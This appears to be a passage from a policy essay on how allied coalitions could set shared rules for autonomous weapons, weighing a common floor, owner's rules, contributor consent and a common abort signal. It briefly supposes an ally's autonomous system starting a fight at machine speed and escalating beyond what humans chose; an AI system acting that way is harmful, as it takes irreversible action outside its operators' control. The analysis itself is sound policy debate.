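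An automatic signature can confirm that a warship is in the shared set of targets, but it cannot replace the Dutch officer who sees civilians on the video, because no person has watched the video before the system signs. States that want a person to check first have to accept the delay. Ten minutes will usually matter little when the target is an oil tanker, but states should say beforehand which attacks justify waiting.

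A second problem is that an adversary may learn how allies' rules differ. Global Security Review warns that an adversary could design provocations that one ally's systems would answer and another's would ignore, then infer the rules from the responses. The article also warns that an ally's system could start a fight at machine speed and leave the United States facing an escalation it did not choose. Its first proposed remedy is for allies to publish standard profiles of what their machines may do, but this would give an adversary some of the same information.

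Allies can reduce this contradiction by publishing the principle and sharing the details only with each other. Knowing that B always protects hospitals gives an enemy little advantage compared with knowing that B's drones need approval north of a certain line and abort when they lose the link. A common floor hides differences between allies better than separate rules do, since every system reacts alike, but the enemy then needs to discover only one set of limits.

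The objection that a common floor gives every member a veto is harder to answer. When the Netherlands declined to bomb the chlorine plant, it kept its own aircraft out of the attack, and the coalition could ask someone else. Under a common floor, one member's refusal would bar the whole coalition from the attack. A state that contributes two staff officers would have as much influence over the rules as one that contributes an aircraft carrier.

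Larger states would probably not accept this for long. They could leave a strict ally out of the coalition, or carry out the disputed attacks under purely national orders, where the ally would see less and have less influence. A floor that is too low could therefore give B less say than a red card does.

### Letting each platform follow its owner's rules

Alternatively, each platform could follow the rules of the state that owns it. X's drone may attack the tanker after an officer approves, Y's drone may attack the warship on its own, and neither state's rules limit the other's drone. This resembles how coalitions already work, and it requires no registry or shared signatures. A coalition could realistically adopt it in time to use autonomous systems next year.

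Following the owner's rules works poorly when an attack combines several countries' contributions. If country Y's radar finds a tanker and country X's drone sinks it, X has followed its own rules with Y's help, and Y's lawyers will ask why Y wasn't consulted. In the AUKUS trials, the owner, the controller and the supplier of the model could be three different states. Following the owner's rules would then ignore the rules that bind the person giving the order.

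A better rule would require permission from every state that contributes something essential to the attack, whether the platform, the operator or the target information. X could sink the tanker with its own drone and data, but it could use Y's radar track only if Y had released the data for that purpose. States with no part in the attack would have no veto, so the two staff officers could no longer delay the aircraft carrier.

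This rule depends on knowing where information came from, but a system such as Maven is designed to merge information from different sources. If one target entry draws on reports from nine countries, all nine count as contributors, and the rule restricts attacks almost as much as a floor for the whole coalition would. Each state could reduce the problem by labeling the data it shares, for example "any lawful use" or "not for attacks on economic targets". The software would have to keep those labels attached when it merges the reports.

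A common way to stop an attack would help under any of these rules. Global Security Review proposes a tested procedure for halting any ally's system. The signal would need strong authentication, because an enemy who copied it could halt the whole force. It also should not let one ally switch off another's missile defence. Otherwise, any one state should be able to stop an attack, even if several had to approve it. If B's officer sees a family climbing into the lorry, the officer should be able to stop another state's munition from hitting it.
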